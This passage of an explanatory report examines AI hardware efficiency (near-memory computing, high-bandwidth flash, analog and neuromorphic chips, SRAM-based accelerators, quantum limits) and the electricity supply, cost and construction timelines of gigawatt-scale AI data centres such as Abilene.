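The simplest version puts arithmetic circuits into the bottom layer of an HBM stack, which already contains some logic. Ma and Patterson estimate that this leaves bandwidth unchanged but cuts power by a factor of two to three. For HBM4, that would lower the energy of reading a bit from about 3 picojoules to between 1 and 1.5. Custom stacks with more connections could increase bandwidth and improve efficiency further, though memory and chip makers might first have to agree on a standard for connecting their products.

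Heat is the main problem with stacking chips, because a stack has less surface area for cooling than the same chips laid side by side. One way to reduce the heat is to run the arithmetic circuits slowly and at low voltage. This suits decode, which does little arithmetic for each byte it reads, but makes the stacks less useful for training.

### High-bandwidth flash

The memory company SanDisk first proposed high-bandwidth flash. A stack could hold 512 gigabytes, while the HBM4 stack in Ma and Patterson's comparison holds 48. But flash is slow to respond and delivers data in blocks of about 4,000 bytes. It also wears out with repeated writing, so it suits model weights and documents better than a KV cache, which changes with every token.

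In *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving* (2026), Yu, Wong and colleagues simulated storing caches in high bandwidth flash. They replayed recorded agent sessions, stretched to five times their length, on 16 simulated B200s running the mixture-of-experts model GLM-5.2. Adding flash behind the HBM cut the total time from 42 hours to 6.5 and the energy by 62 percent, from 76.8 to 28.9 megajoules. Most of the savings came from keeping old caches instead of recomputing them. With sessions of the original length, the energy saving was only 23 percent.

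The added capacity doesn't always save energy. Moving the model's weights to flash as well raised energy use by 35 percent in the long sessions, because reading flash takes more energy than reading HBM. Qwen3-32B, an ordinary model, finished 21 percent sooner with flash but used 16 percent more energy. It reads its whole cache for every token, whereas GLM-5.2 reads only selected parts.

Wear could also be a serious problem. When the simulated server ran Qwen3-32B and took requests in order of arrival, its flash lasted about a year. Giving priority to requests whose caches were already in memory, and keeping a tenth of the space free, extended this to 13.6 years. That estimate assumes each cell survives 100,000 rewrites.

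### Multiplying in a grid of resistors

A more radical approach uses the memory cells themselves to multiply. Picture a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a resistor at each crossing. The conductance of a resistor, the inverse of its resistance, represents a weight. The computer applies voltages to the horizontal wires to represent the inputs. By Ohm's law, the current through each resistor is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up on the vertical wire. Column $j$ therefore carries

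$$I_j = \sum_i V_i\, G_{ij}$$

This is an inner product. For the lists (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), let 0.1 volts stand for 1 among the inputs and one microsiemens for 1 among the weights. The current is then

$$0.1 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 6 = 3.2\ \text{microamperes}$$

Each 0.1 microampere stands for 1, so the answer is 32. The other columns compute their own inner products at the same time, so a 1,000-by-1,000 grid performs a million multiplications in one step. Since conductance can't be negative, designers often use two resistors per weight and subtract one current from the other.

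The resistors are memory devices that keep their state without power. In phase-change memory, for example, a short pulse of heat switches a material between a crystalline state that conducts well and a glassy state that conducts poorly. Intermediate states can represent intermediate weights.

The multiplication itself takes very little energy. A device with a conductance of 5 microsiemens, held at 0.2 volts for 10 nanoseconds, turns about 2 femtojoules into heat. That covers one multiplication and one addition, which together take about 130 femtojoules on Rubin at its peak efficiency with 4-bit numbers. The grid also avoids fetching the weight from memory, which would take at least 12,000 femtojoules for a 4-bit weight in HBM.

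### What analog computing costs

The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert each input into a voltage and each output current back into a number. Suppose reading a current to 8-bit precision takes 2 picojoules. In a column of 1,000 devices, that adds 2 femtojoules per multiplication, which doubles the energy. In a column of 100, it adds 20 femtojoules.

Longer columns spread the converter's energy over more multiplications but need more precise readings. The sum of 1,000 products of 4-bit whole numbers can take about 225,000 different values, which requires 18 bits. If each extra bit doubles the converter's energy, an exact reading takes about 2,000 picojoules, or 2 per multiplication, and the chip loses its advantage over digital arithmetic. Designers therefore accept rounded results.

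The devices also introduce errors, because two devices given the same weight differ slightly and their conductances drift over time. If each of 1,000 products in a neural network is off by a random 5 percent, their sum can also be off by about 5 percent. The errors partly cancel, but so do the products, since some are positive and some negative. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AI+HW 2035*, call noise, drift and uneven response "largely unresolved barriers" for large grids. They suggest training models to tolerate noise and recalibrating the chips as they run.

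IBM's analog research chip HERMES falls far short of the theoretical efficiency of the bare grid. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* lists 2.48 trillion operations per joule in its more precise mode and 9.76 trillion in its less precise one. The H100 reaches 2.8 trillion with 8-bit numbers, and Rubin 7.6 trillion. HERMES, however, uses an older manufacturing process and needs no batching to reach its figures, because its weights are already in place.

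Capacity is another limit. A model with 70 billion weights would fill 70,000 grids of 1,000 by 1,000 devices, or twice as many with two devices per weight. If a chip can't hold the whole model, it has to fetch the missing weights from outside and write them into the grid, which spends energy on the data movement the grid was supposed to avoid. Grids also come in fixed sizes, so layers that don't match them leave devices unused.

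Training also requires changing the weights. *Energy-efficiency Limits on Training AI Systems using Learning-in-Memory* (Chen, Leugering and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing in memory saves energy on reading weights but not on writing them, which takes more energy than reading them in devices of this kind. In resistive memory, the paper puts the energy barrier to a write at up to 1 picojoule.

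The importance of the energy used to write weights depends on how often the weights change. Rewriting a trillion weights at 1 picojoule each takes 1 joule, while one update in the example training run takes 84 megajoules because it covers 4 million tokens. Real writes need several pulses and checks, but even a thousand times the energy would be only about 0.001% of the energy for the update. Precision is a bigger obstacle, since training makes many changes that are too small for a noisy device to record.

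The 2024 paper proposes devices that are easy to change early in training and become harder to change as the weights settle. It projects that such a system could train a model with 10¹⁵ parameters, roughly the number of synapses in a brain, using 10⁸ to 10⁹ joules. The estimate is theoretical and assumes only 10²⁸ FLOP of training. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size would need 1.2 × 10³² FLOP, or 12,000 times as much.

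### Spiking chips

In a spiking neural network, each artificial neuron adds up its inputs over time and sends a short signal, or spike, when the total passes a threshold. A neuron that receives no spikes has nothing to compute. In *AI is hitting a wall*, Roy gives the example of a rescue drone whose camera reports only the pixels that change. When little moves, the chip does less computation and the battery lasts longer.

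Language models can use the same principle without spikes. If an input to a matrix is zero, the chip can skip all the weights that would multiply it. GPUs gain little from this when the zeros are scattered irregularly, because they are designed to fetch and process numbers in large regular blocks. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to set small values to zero, which eliminated up to 76 percent of its multiplications with little loss of accuracy.

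The savings in memory reads shrink when several people use the model at once, because each person's text produces zeros in different places. If a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs are zero and the patterns are independent, the share of weights that the chip must fetch for $n$ users is

$$1 - \rho^{\,n}$$

With $\rho = 0.76$, this is 24 percent for one user, 75 percent for five and over 99 percent for twenty. The chip can still skip arithmetic for each user, but batching has already made the energy used for memory reads small per user. Spiking chips therefore suit robots and sensors better than busy data centres.

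Most digital spiking chips spread small blocks of SRAM among their processing circuits. Yousefzadeh and colleagues argue that this has created a new memory wall on the chip itself. One circuit can do the work of hundreds of neurons in turn, but each neuron needs its own memory at all times. As a result, memory takes up more than 80 percent of the area of recent chips.

Their measurements of a 22-nanometre process show why no single kind of on-chip memory solves the problem:

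| On-chip memory | Energy to read a bit (femtojoules) | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Small register files | under 5 | over 2 square micrometres per bit |
| SRAM blocks, 1 kilobit to 1 megabit | about 5 to 80 | smaller per bit in larger blocks |
| Large magnetic memory (MRAM) | thousands | under 0.1 square micrometres per bit |

Storing 70 billion 8-bit weights in register files would take more than a square metre of silicon, or about 1,300 chips of the largest size that manufacturers can print in one piece. MRAM would reduce this to about 65 chips, but reading it takes about as much energy per bit as reading HBM.

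Chips also waste much of their memory. Running the image-recognition network MobileNet on Intel's first Loihi chip took 16 chips with a total of 4 gigabits of memory. The network's weights needed only 36 megabits, so less than 1 percent of the memory held useful weights. The best of the four designs that Yousefzadeh and colleagues list reached about 30 percent.

### Language models on brain-like chips

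Intel's Loihi 2, a digital chip with 120 small cores, has produced some of the best results for language models on neuromorphic hardware. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 370 million parameters adapted for the chip. The model's weights take only three values, so multiplication becomes addition or subtraction. The model also condenses earlier text into a fixed-size summary instead of storing it in a growing KV cache.

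In preliminary tests on a 32-chip system, the model used about 0.4 joules per output token. A conventional model of similar size used 0.7 to 1.2 joules on a hand-sized Nvidia Jetson. The comparison somewhat favors Loihi 2, because the models on the Jetson used 16-bit numbers. The Loihi model also scored lower on a set of language tests, averaging 39.6, while a 500-million-parameter model on the Jetson averaged 51.1.

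Loihi 2's energy advantage was much larger against an H100, which used about 10 joules per token to run the same model for one user. But an H100 is almost idle when it runs such a small model for one person. When the H100 processed a 16,000-token prompt, which gave it far more to do at once, it used 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 for Loihi 2.

The table compares these results with measurements of larger models. The last two rows repeat results from Luo and colleagues and Chung and colleagues. NorthPole is an IBM research chip that keeps all its data in SRAM.

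| Hardware | Model size | Users at once | Joules per output token | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 370 million | 1 | 0.4 | Loihi system |
| Nvidia Jetson | 400 million | 1 | 0.7–1.2 | Main components |
| Nvidia H100 | 370 million | 1 | 10 | GPU test |
| IBM NorthPole | 8 billion | 28 | 0.97 | Whole servers |
| Two Nvidia GPUs | 27 billion | about 20 | 0.92 | Whole server |
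| Nvidia B200 | 32 billion | up to 512 | 0.15 | GPU only |

These tests used different prompts and counted the energy used by different parts of the machine, so small differences mean little. But the B200 ran a model 86 times as large as Loihi 2's and used less than half as much energy per token. Sharing each weight among hundreds of users saved more energy than keeping the weights on the chip.

Published claims for Loihi 2 go further. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites energy use up to ten times lower than that of small GPUs. Richter and colleagues project a 16-fold energy saving per token with their method of skipping zeros, but they calculated this from earlier measurements of the dense model. They write that only one language model with a billion parameters has run on neuromorphic hardware. *SpikeToken* (2026) points out that each parameter needs its own synapse on such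 a chip, and that current language models have more parameters than the largest neuromorphic systems have synapses.

### Chips that keep everything in SRAM

SRAM can also serve ordinary neural networks. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 84 NorthPole cards, each with 224 megabytes of on-chip memory. All the weights and KV caches stayed on the chips. The system drew 10 kilowatts and generated 10,341 tokens a second for 28 users.

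NorthPole gave each user a new token every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 357 a second. The GPU server in the table gave each user about 75 a second while running a model more than three times as large. NorthPole's main advantage is therefore speed, though it would compare better on energy if it were not made with an older 12-nanometre process.

Limited memory capacity quickly raises the energy used per token. When DeBole and colleagues doubled the context from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, only 14 users fitted and output fell by half, which at the same power doubles the energy per token. A model with 120 billion parameters needs 440 cards. Kimi K3, with about 1,490 gigabytes of 4-bit weights, would need about 7,800 cards, or 27 full racks, before storing any caches. Six of Nvidia's Rubin packages can hold the same weights.

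The start-ups Cerebras and Groq filled very large chips with SRAM to avoid using DRAM, and Cerebras made a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer. Ma and Patterson write that this approach was plausible when the companies began, about a decade ago, but that language models soon outgrew the memory. Both companies later added external DRAM. According to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026), the shortage of memory also made Groq's output per watt too low for most large installations.

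Nvidia has since hired most of Groq's engineers and now sells racks of Groq chips to work alongside its GPUs. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* shows the trade-off between memory speed and capacity. A Groq 3 chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM and can read 150 terabytes a second, while a Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM and can read 22 terabytes a second. The Groq chip can read its entire memory in about 3 microseconds, and the GPU needs 13 milliseconds. A rack of 256 Groq chips has only 128 gigabytes of SRAM, so Nvidia adds 12 terabytes of ordinary DRAM.

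ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that GPUs in these machines process the prompt and handle the part of decode that uses the KV cache, while the Groq chips do most of the rest. Adding Groq chips raises output up to fivefold at the highest speeds per user, but GPUs alone remain more efficient at lower speeds. Nvidia advertises up to 35 times as much output per megawatt for models with a trillion parameters, though that figure is a projection.

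### Why quantum computers suit other problems

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing the state of $n$ qubits takes $2^n$ numbers, called amplitudes, so 37 qubits have more amplitudes than a 70-billion-parameter model has weights. This can make quantum computers look ideal for AI.

The difficulty is getting the data in and out. Setting 70 billion amplitudes takes roughly 70 billion operations, because no weight can be predicted from the others. At a million operations a second, loading the model would take more than 19 hours. Measuring the qubits then gives only 37 bits and destroys the state, so the computer would have to load the weights again for the next run. A special quantum memory could provide the data faster, but it would still need hardware for every stored number.

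Quantum computers do best when a short input leads to an enormous calculation with a short answer. To break a common form of encryption, for example, a computer has to find the factors of a number only 2,048 bits long. Simulating a molecule is similar, since a few numbers describe it but the behaviour of its electrons is very hard to calculate.

For many other tasks, the known quantum speedup is too small to help much. A quantum computer can search $N$ possibilities in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps. If a conventional computer makes a billion checks in the time that a quantum computer makes one, the quantum computer is faster only when there are more than 10¹⁸ possibilities. A search for solutions to a short formula could involve that many possibilities, but a database with that many entries would be impractically large.

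*AI+HW 2035* predicts that in six to ten years quantum processors will assist AI with optimisation, sampling and simulation, while conventional machines do the rest. Better simulations could produce useful training data, but they wouldn't reduce the energy needed to read a language model's weights.

### The thousandfold target

The same paper, whose 30 authors include researchers at Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and IBM, proposes making AI a thousand times as efficient within ten years. It predicts a hundredfold gain in five years with "high confidence" and a thousandfold gain in six to ten years with "moderate confidence". The thousand is the product of three factors:

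| Source of the gain | Target | Yearly gain needed over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and models | 10 times | 26 percent |
| Silicon and how fully it is used | 20 times | 35 percent |
| Whole systems | 5 times | 17 percent |

The silicon target is close to the present trend, which Epoch AI estimates at about 40 percent a year. That rate would give a factor of 29 in ten years. However, much of the past gain came from using numbers with fewer bits, and future gains would have to come from new sources such as stacked memory.

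The target for algorithms seems modest compared with the 23-fold gain in one year that Google credited to better models, though a shift to smaller models may explain part of that gain.

A fivefold gain from whole systems is harder to explain. In Google's measurement, accelerators used 0.14 of the 0.24 Wh per prompt, so eliminating all the other energy use would improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.7. The rest would have to come from keeping the accelerators busier. *AI+HW 2035* says that real systems often run at 5 to 20 percent utilization and sets a goal of at least 60 percent. But it also includes utilization in the silicon target, so the silicon and system gains may overlap.

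A thousandfold gain on a fixed task is therefore possible, but mainly if algorithms improve by much more than a factor of ten. The paper offers little reason to expect it from hardware alone. Its preferred measure, "intelligence per joule", has no agreed unit, so success would be hard to verify. Elsewhere the paper describes success in ten years as a more than hundredfold gain in end-to-end energy efficiency, which is a much easier goal.

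New hardware would also have to attract customers before its software was mature, and programmers before it had many customers. The paper calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and recommends that cloud companies, chip designers and memory makers invest together. It also recommends compilers that work across different chips, common standards and publicly funded test facilities. Chips take years to design while models change within months, so a chip that suits only one kind of model may be out of date when it arrives.

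Groq's chips avoided some of these obstacles by working within an existing system. They fit into Nvidia's standard racks, programmers can use them through Nvidia's CUDA software, and GPUs do the work that needs more memory. High-bandwidth flash and logic in the base of an HBM stack could enter data centres in the same way, since both extend memory systems that accelerators already use. Analog grids and spiking chips would require much larger changes to models and software.

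## Powering a gigawatt data centre

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is one of the largest AI data centres in the world, and its history is unusually well documented in satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the campus cost $31.2 billion and that its computers can draw 824 megawatts. The price of electricity hardly matters for such a site because it makes up less than a tenth of the yearly cost. Getting a large supply quickly is much harder than paying for it. Waits for grid connections and turbines have delayed some sites by months or years, but by late 2026 they had not stopped the growth of AI computing.

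### From the power plant to the chip

Abilene has a grid connection and its own gas turbines. A 200-megawatt substation was enough for the first two buildings, according to Epoch AI, and a one-gigawatt substation followed in 2026. Crusoe, which builds the campus, also has a permit for a 360-megawatt gas plant. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* explains that Crusoe bought turbines derived from aircraft engines because the larger ones that utilities prefer had waiting times of up to seven years.

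A simple-cycle gas turbine is faster to install than a combined-cycle plant but burns more gas for the same amount of electricity. It typically turns less than 40 percent of the energy in its fuel into electricity and releases the rest as hot exhaust. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine and reaches about 60 percent.

Power arrives at a large site at more than 100,000 volts, while a chip runs on about one volt. Each conversion in between turns some of the energy into heat. The table shows where 100 megawatts goes at a site with air-cooled chillers. Its values are round assumptions for an ordinary design, not measurements from Abilene.

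| Step | Assumed loss or use | Megawatts lost or used | Megawatts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers at the substation and buildings | 2 percent | 2 | 98 |
| Cooling | 15 megawatts | 15 | 83 |
| Backup batteries and wiring | 5 percent | 4 | 79 |
| Power supplies in the racks | 4 percent | 3 | 76 |
| Voltage regulators beside the chips | 10 percent | 8 | 68 |

Operators call the power that enters the racks "IT power". It is 79 megawatts in this example, and Abilene's 824 megawatts is also IT power. The chips get less because the last two losses happen inside the racks.

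Higher voltages reduce the loss in wires. A cable with resistance $R$ that delivers power $P$ at voltage $V$ carries a current of $P/V$, so it turns this much power into heat:

$$P_{\text{loss}} = \left(\frac{P}{V}\right)^2 R$$

A rack that draws 120 kilowatts needs about 2,200 amperes at 54 volts but only 150 at 800 volts. In the same cable, the higher voltage would cut the power loss by a factor of about 220. Engineers use part of this gain to make the cables thinner, since copper that carries thousands of amperes is bulky. *NVIDIA Pushes the AI Factory From Rack to Asset Class* (Vincent, 2026) describes Nvidia's plan to move to 800-volt direct current, which would also remove some of the power conversions.

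### Cooling and sudden swings in load

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. A chiller works like a refrigerator, using electricity to pump that heat outside. If it moves five joules of heat for each joule of electricity, cooling needs about a fifth as much power as the computers do. On a hot afternoon it may move only three joules, and cooling then needs about a third as much power as the computers.

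A site needs enough power for its hottest hours. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) equates 200 megawatts of IT power at Abilene with about 300 megawatts for the whole site, a ratio of 1.5, compared with 1.27 in the table. At a ratio of 1.5, the finished campus needs up to 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that chillers are too large to hide, so analysts can find them in satellite images and estimate from them how much power a building can use.

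AI computers also change their power use abruptly. In a training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results. The International Energy Agency reports repeated swings of more than half a data centre's rated load within a second. At a campus as large as the one in Abilene, a swing could exceed 400 megawatts. The Star's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026) reports that such swings make batteries, generators and cooling systems fail or wear out early.

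Batteries can absorb the swings in power demand by charging when the chips pause and discharging when they resume. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published by the IEA in April 2026, estimates that data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030.

### Nvidia's 60 percent

In October 2026, Nvidia said that as little as 60 percent of the power a data centre consumes goes to AI work. *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026) reports that failures and restarts account for another 10 percent.

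The second loss occurs because, when one chip fails, the whole training run may have to stop and go back to the last saved copy of the model. If a run saves a copy every hour and fails every five hours, it repeats an average of half an hour of work after each failure, which wastes 10 percent of the energy.

Nvidia's figure is plausible for an inefficient site. In the table, 68 of the 100 megawatts reach the chips, and subtracting 10 for failures leaves 58. But some data centres lose less. In Google's measurement of its chat service, cooling and power conversion took only about 8 percent of the energy. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to emphasise these losses, since it promotes new power systems that would reduce them.

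Nor does the remaining 60 percent all go into arithmetic, since chips also use power to fetch data and while they wait for it.

### How long Abilene took

| Date | Event | IT power in use (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| June 2025 | First racks of Nvidia GB200 chips arrive | 0 |
| September 2025 | Building 1 opens | 103 |
| December 2025 | Building 2 opens | 206 |
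| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 open | 412 |
| September 2026 | Oracle confirms delivery of six buildings | 618 |
| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 open | 824 |

Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Most of these dates are Epoch AI's estimates. It based the date for the last two buildings on how far along they looked in March. If that estimate is right, the campus took 29 months. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to 3.6 years for the large sites that Epoch AI tracks.

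The first building took only 16 months, partly because Crusoe did not wait for a new grid connection. In Northern Virginia, which has many data centres, such a connection used to take two years and can now take seven. Ohio's largest utility stopped accepting connection requests for a time. Crusoe applied for its gas plant five months before OpenAI announced the project in January 2025, and Texas approved the plant in six days.

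Later buildings fell behind schedule. According to building permits, Crusoe planned to finish buildings 3 and 4 in March 2026. They looked complete from above that month, but Oracle wrote in late April that only 200 megawatts were in operation. Cleanview concluded from a Crusoe press release that the two buildings were still offline in June, which would put their start somewhat later than Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI moved its date for buildings 7 and 8 from July to November.

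No single part clearly explains the delay. The first racks arrived three months before building 1 was ready, so chips were not the problem at the start. The one-gigawatt substation was still unfinished in January 2026, which may have held up the buildings that needed it. Problems with power and cooling equipment also took the campus offline for days at a time during its first winter. In March, OpenAI cancelled its plans to expand at Abilene, and Microsoft later took the extra capacity.

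Amazon started its campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at around the same time as the Abilene site, but used grid power instead of generating its own. Cleanview estimates that New Carlisle passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. The grid was faster in this case, but two sites can't show which method is faster in general, because so much depends on the local grid. An on-site plant makes sense where a grid connection would take seven years, but not where the utility already has spare capacity.

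Other sites have had trouble with permits. New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline for a planned 2.45-gigawatt OpenAI site, and a Microsoft supplier in New Jersey has repeatedly failed to get an air permit for 400 megawatts of ship engines. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres and that another OpenAI site faces local opposition in Michigan.

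### Why price matters less than time

One gigawatt running for a whole year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 6 cents each, that costs

$$10^6\ \text{kW} \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} \times \$0.06 \approx \$526\ \text{million}$$

Abilene would pay about $650 million a year if it drew its full 1.2 gigawatts all the time. Most of its $31.2 billion capital cost is for computers that may be out of date in about five years. Spreading the total over five years gives $6.2 billion a year, nearly ten times the electricity bill:

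| Electricity price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity per year | Electricity and capital per year | Share spent on electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | $0.65 billion | $6.9 billion | 9 percent |
| 12 cents | $1.3 billion | $7.5 billion | 17 percent |
| 20 cents | $2.2 billion | $8.4 billion | 26 percent |

Doubling the price of electricity therefore raises the total by only about 9 percent. An aluminium smelter could not absorb the same price change, because it uses about 14,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne and would have to spend $840 more to make a tonne that sells for a few thousand dollars. Data-centre companies can therefore outbid most other industrial buyers for power.

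Each month that a finished campus with a five-year life waits for power wastes about $520 million of its value, almost as much as a gigawatt of electricity costs in a year. Paying 12 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 6 for all five years would add $3.2 billion, which is worthwhile if it lets the campus open more than about six months earlier. This calculation excludes the revenue the company would lose by waiting.

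Crusoe's spending fits this calculation. A data-centre building without chips usually costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, puts the company's cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. The extra $8 billion to $10 billion would buy a gigawatt of grid electricity for 16 to 19 years at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and Crusoe still has to pay for the gas. If Lochmiller's figure applies to all of Abilene, buildings and power plants account for about half of Epoch AI's $31.2 billion total. That leaves so little for chips that the total may be too low.

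Nvidia also watches the supply of power closely, because customers can't use its chips without it. The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company tracks "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell around the world".

A buyer can pay more to get a turbine sooner, but higher spending can't quickly shorten the wait for buyers overall. The three largest makers of combined-cycle turbines lost money on overcapacity in the early 2000s, so they chose to raise prices rather than expand much. Buyers then turned to turbines based on aircraft engines, and waiting times for those grew too.

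### How much electricity data centres use

National and world electricity totals are usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before. Consumption by data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50 percent. The April report projected that all data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity.

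In November, the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* raised this projection slightly. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) puts the new figure at roughly 1,000 TWh in the Stated Policies Scenario, the IEA's forecast based on governments' existing and announced policies.

Data centres remain a small part of world electricity demand. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts total consumption at 28,600 TWh in 2025 and forecasts 30,700 TWh in 2027. If data centre consumption grows at a steady rate to 950 TWh in 2030, it will account for about 150 TWh, or 7 percent, of that 2,100 TWh increase. Other sources of growth include factories, air conditioners and electric vehicles.

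The share is larger in the United States. Downing's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity* (2026) reports a Harvard-led estimate that 403 very large data centres there used about 82 TWh in a year, a combined average of 9.4 gigawatts, with gas and coal supplying 54 percent. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that total US electricity consumption will grow by more than 420 TWh over five years, with data centres a major cause.

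Forecasts further ahead are much less stable. In July 2026, the research firm BloombergNEF forecast that US data centres would need 194 gigawatts in 2035, a fifth of the country's power. James (2026) notes in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* that the firm had forecast 106 gigawatts only seven months earlier. The forecast before that, from April 2025, was about 78 gigawatts.

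Much of the new power will come from fossil fuels. The IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60 percent of the electricity for US data centres in 2030, and coal to supply nearly half in China (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). In the European Union, renewables should supply about 70 percent.

### Will power stop growth before 2030?

Amir (2026), in *Could data center growth halt by 2030?*, reports that the research firm Gartner thinks access to power, rather than the supply of chips, may limit AI by 2030. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026), more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are stuck in queues for a grid connection. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the IEA's November outlook lists 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of about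 50 gigawatts, and that power supply is barely keeping up.

Epoch AI and others reply that gas, solar power, batteries and flexible demand can together meet AI's power needs. Data-centre companies can afford options that are too expensive for most buyers.

Gas is the most direct option, but also the one most affected by shortages. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but only about a fifth of the US projects have started clearing land or building. On-site plants need 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre uses, to keep it running when an engine fails. OpenAI's second Texas site, Shackelford, has a permit for up to 620 gas engines. Cleanview puts their combined capacity at about 2.58 gigawatts, for 1.4 gigawatts of planned IT power plus cooling.

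Solar farms are quicker to build, but they produce nothing at night. If panels average a quarter of their peak output, a steady supply of one gigawatt takes four gigawatts of panels. Covering 16 hours without useful sun also takes 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries, and a run of cloudy days would still require a backup. Small nuclear reactors avoid this problem, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that planned deals between their developers and data-centre operators have grown from 25 to 45 gigawatts. Few of these reactors are likely to run before 2030.

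Data centres that can draw less from the grid at peak times require less new construction. Utilities build grids for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so they have spare capacity most of the time. A data centre that switches to batteries or pauses training for 50 peak hours a year loses at most 0.6 percent of its running time, and the utility may be able to connect it without building new lines first. The IEA estimates that better grid technology and such flexible connections could make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts in the queues.

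New electricity supply in 2026 so far supports the optimists' view of total supply. The IEA forecasts that solar farms worldwide will generate about 600 TWh more in 2026 than in 2025. That increase is more than all data centres used in 2025, and about six times the yearly growth needed for their use to reach 1,000 TWh in 2030. But other users need electricity too, and much of the increase is in the wrong places, since a new solar farm in China cannot supply a data centre waiting for a grid connection in Virginia.

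Results at individual projects are more mixed. Power has made these projects slower and more expensive but has not stopped them. Abilene added about 618 megawatts of IT power during 2026, if Epoch AI's estimate for the last two buildings is right, and New Carlisle passed one gigawatt. Both are evidence that developers can still connect very large sites. But Abilene's expansion came months late, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* lists no IT power in use at Shackelford as of July.

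The two sides also assume different growth rates. The IEA projects that electricity consumption by AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, growing by about 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate. If 50 percent growth continued for five years, consumption would rise 7.6-fold instead. The IEA says that bottlenecks, including shortages of high-bandwidth memory, finance and power, make the fastest near-term scenarios less likely. Electricity supply could therefore meet the IEA's projection and still limit AI companies to building much less than they would like.

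### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the queues by putting data centres in space, where panels in a suitable orbit receive almost constant sunlight. At 25 percent efficiency, one gigawatt takes about 2.9 square kilometres of panels. Cooling is harder than on the ground, because with no air or water outside, a spacecraft can lose heat only as radiation. A flat radiator of area $A$ and temperature $T$ gives off this much power from its two sides:

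$$P = 2\,\varepsilon\,\sigma A\,T^4$$

Here $\sigma$ is a physical constant, $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and $\varepsilon$ measures how well the surface radiates. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$ and a temperature of 57 °C, radiating one gigawatt requires at least 0.8 square kilometres of radiators.

The main obstacle to orbital data centres is the cost of launching them. If panels, radiators and computers together weigh 10 kilograms per kilowatt, a gigawatt data centre weighs 10,000 tonnes. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching it would cost $15 billion, about as much as 28 years of electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. At $200 per kilogram, it would cost $2 billion, less than the penalty for a six-month delay at Abilene. Orbital data centres could then make sense as a way to save time, though broken chips would still be hard to replace.

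Orbital data centres do not yet change the supply of AI computing. The computers at the Abilene data centre alone can use several thousand times as much power as the International Space Station's solar arrays produce.

### Why efficient chips have not lowered demand

The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If people had kept using AI in the same way, its electricity use would have fallen sharply. Simple questions already need so little energy that answering every conventional internet search in the world with a short AI-generated text would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centres consume.

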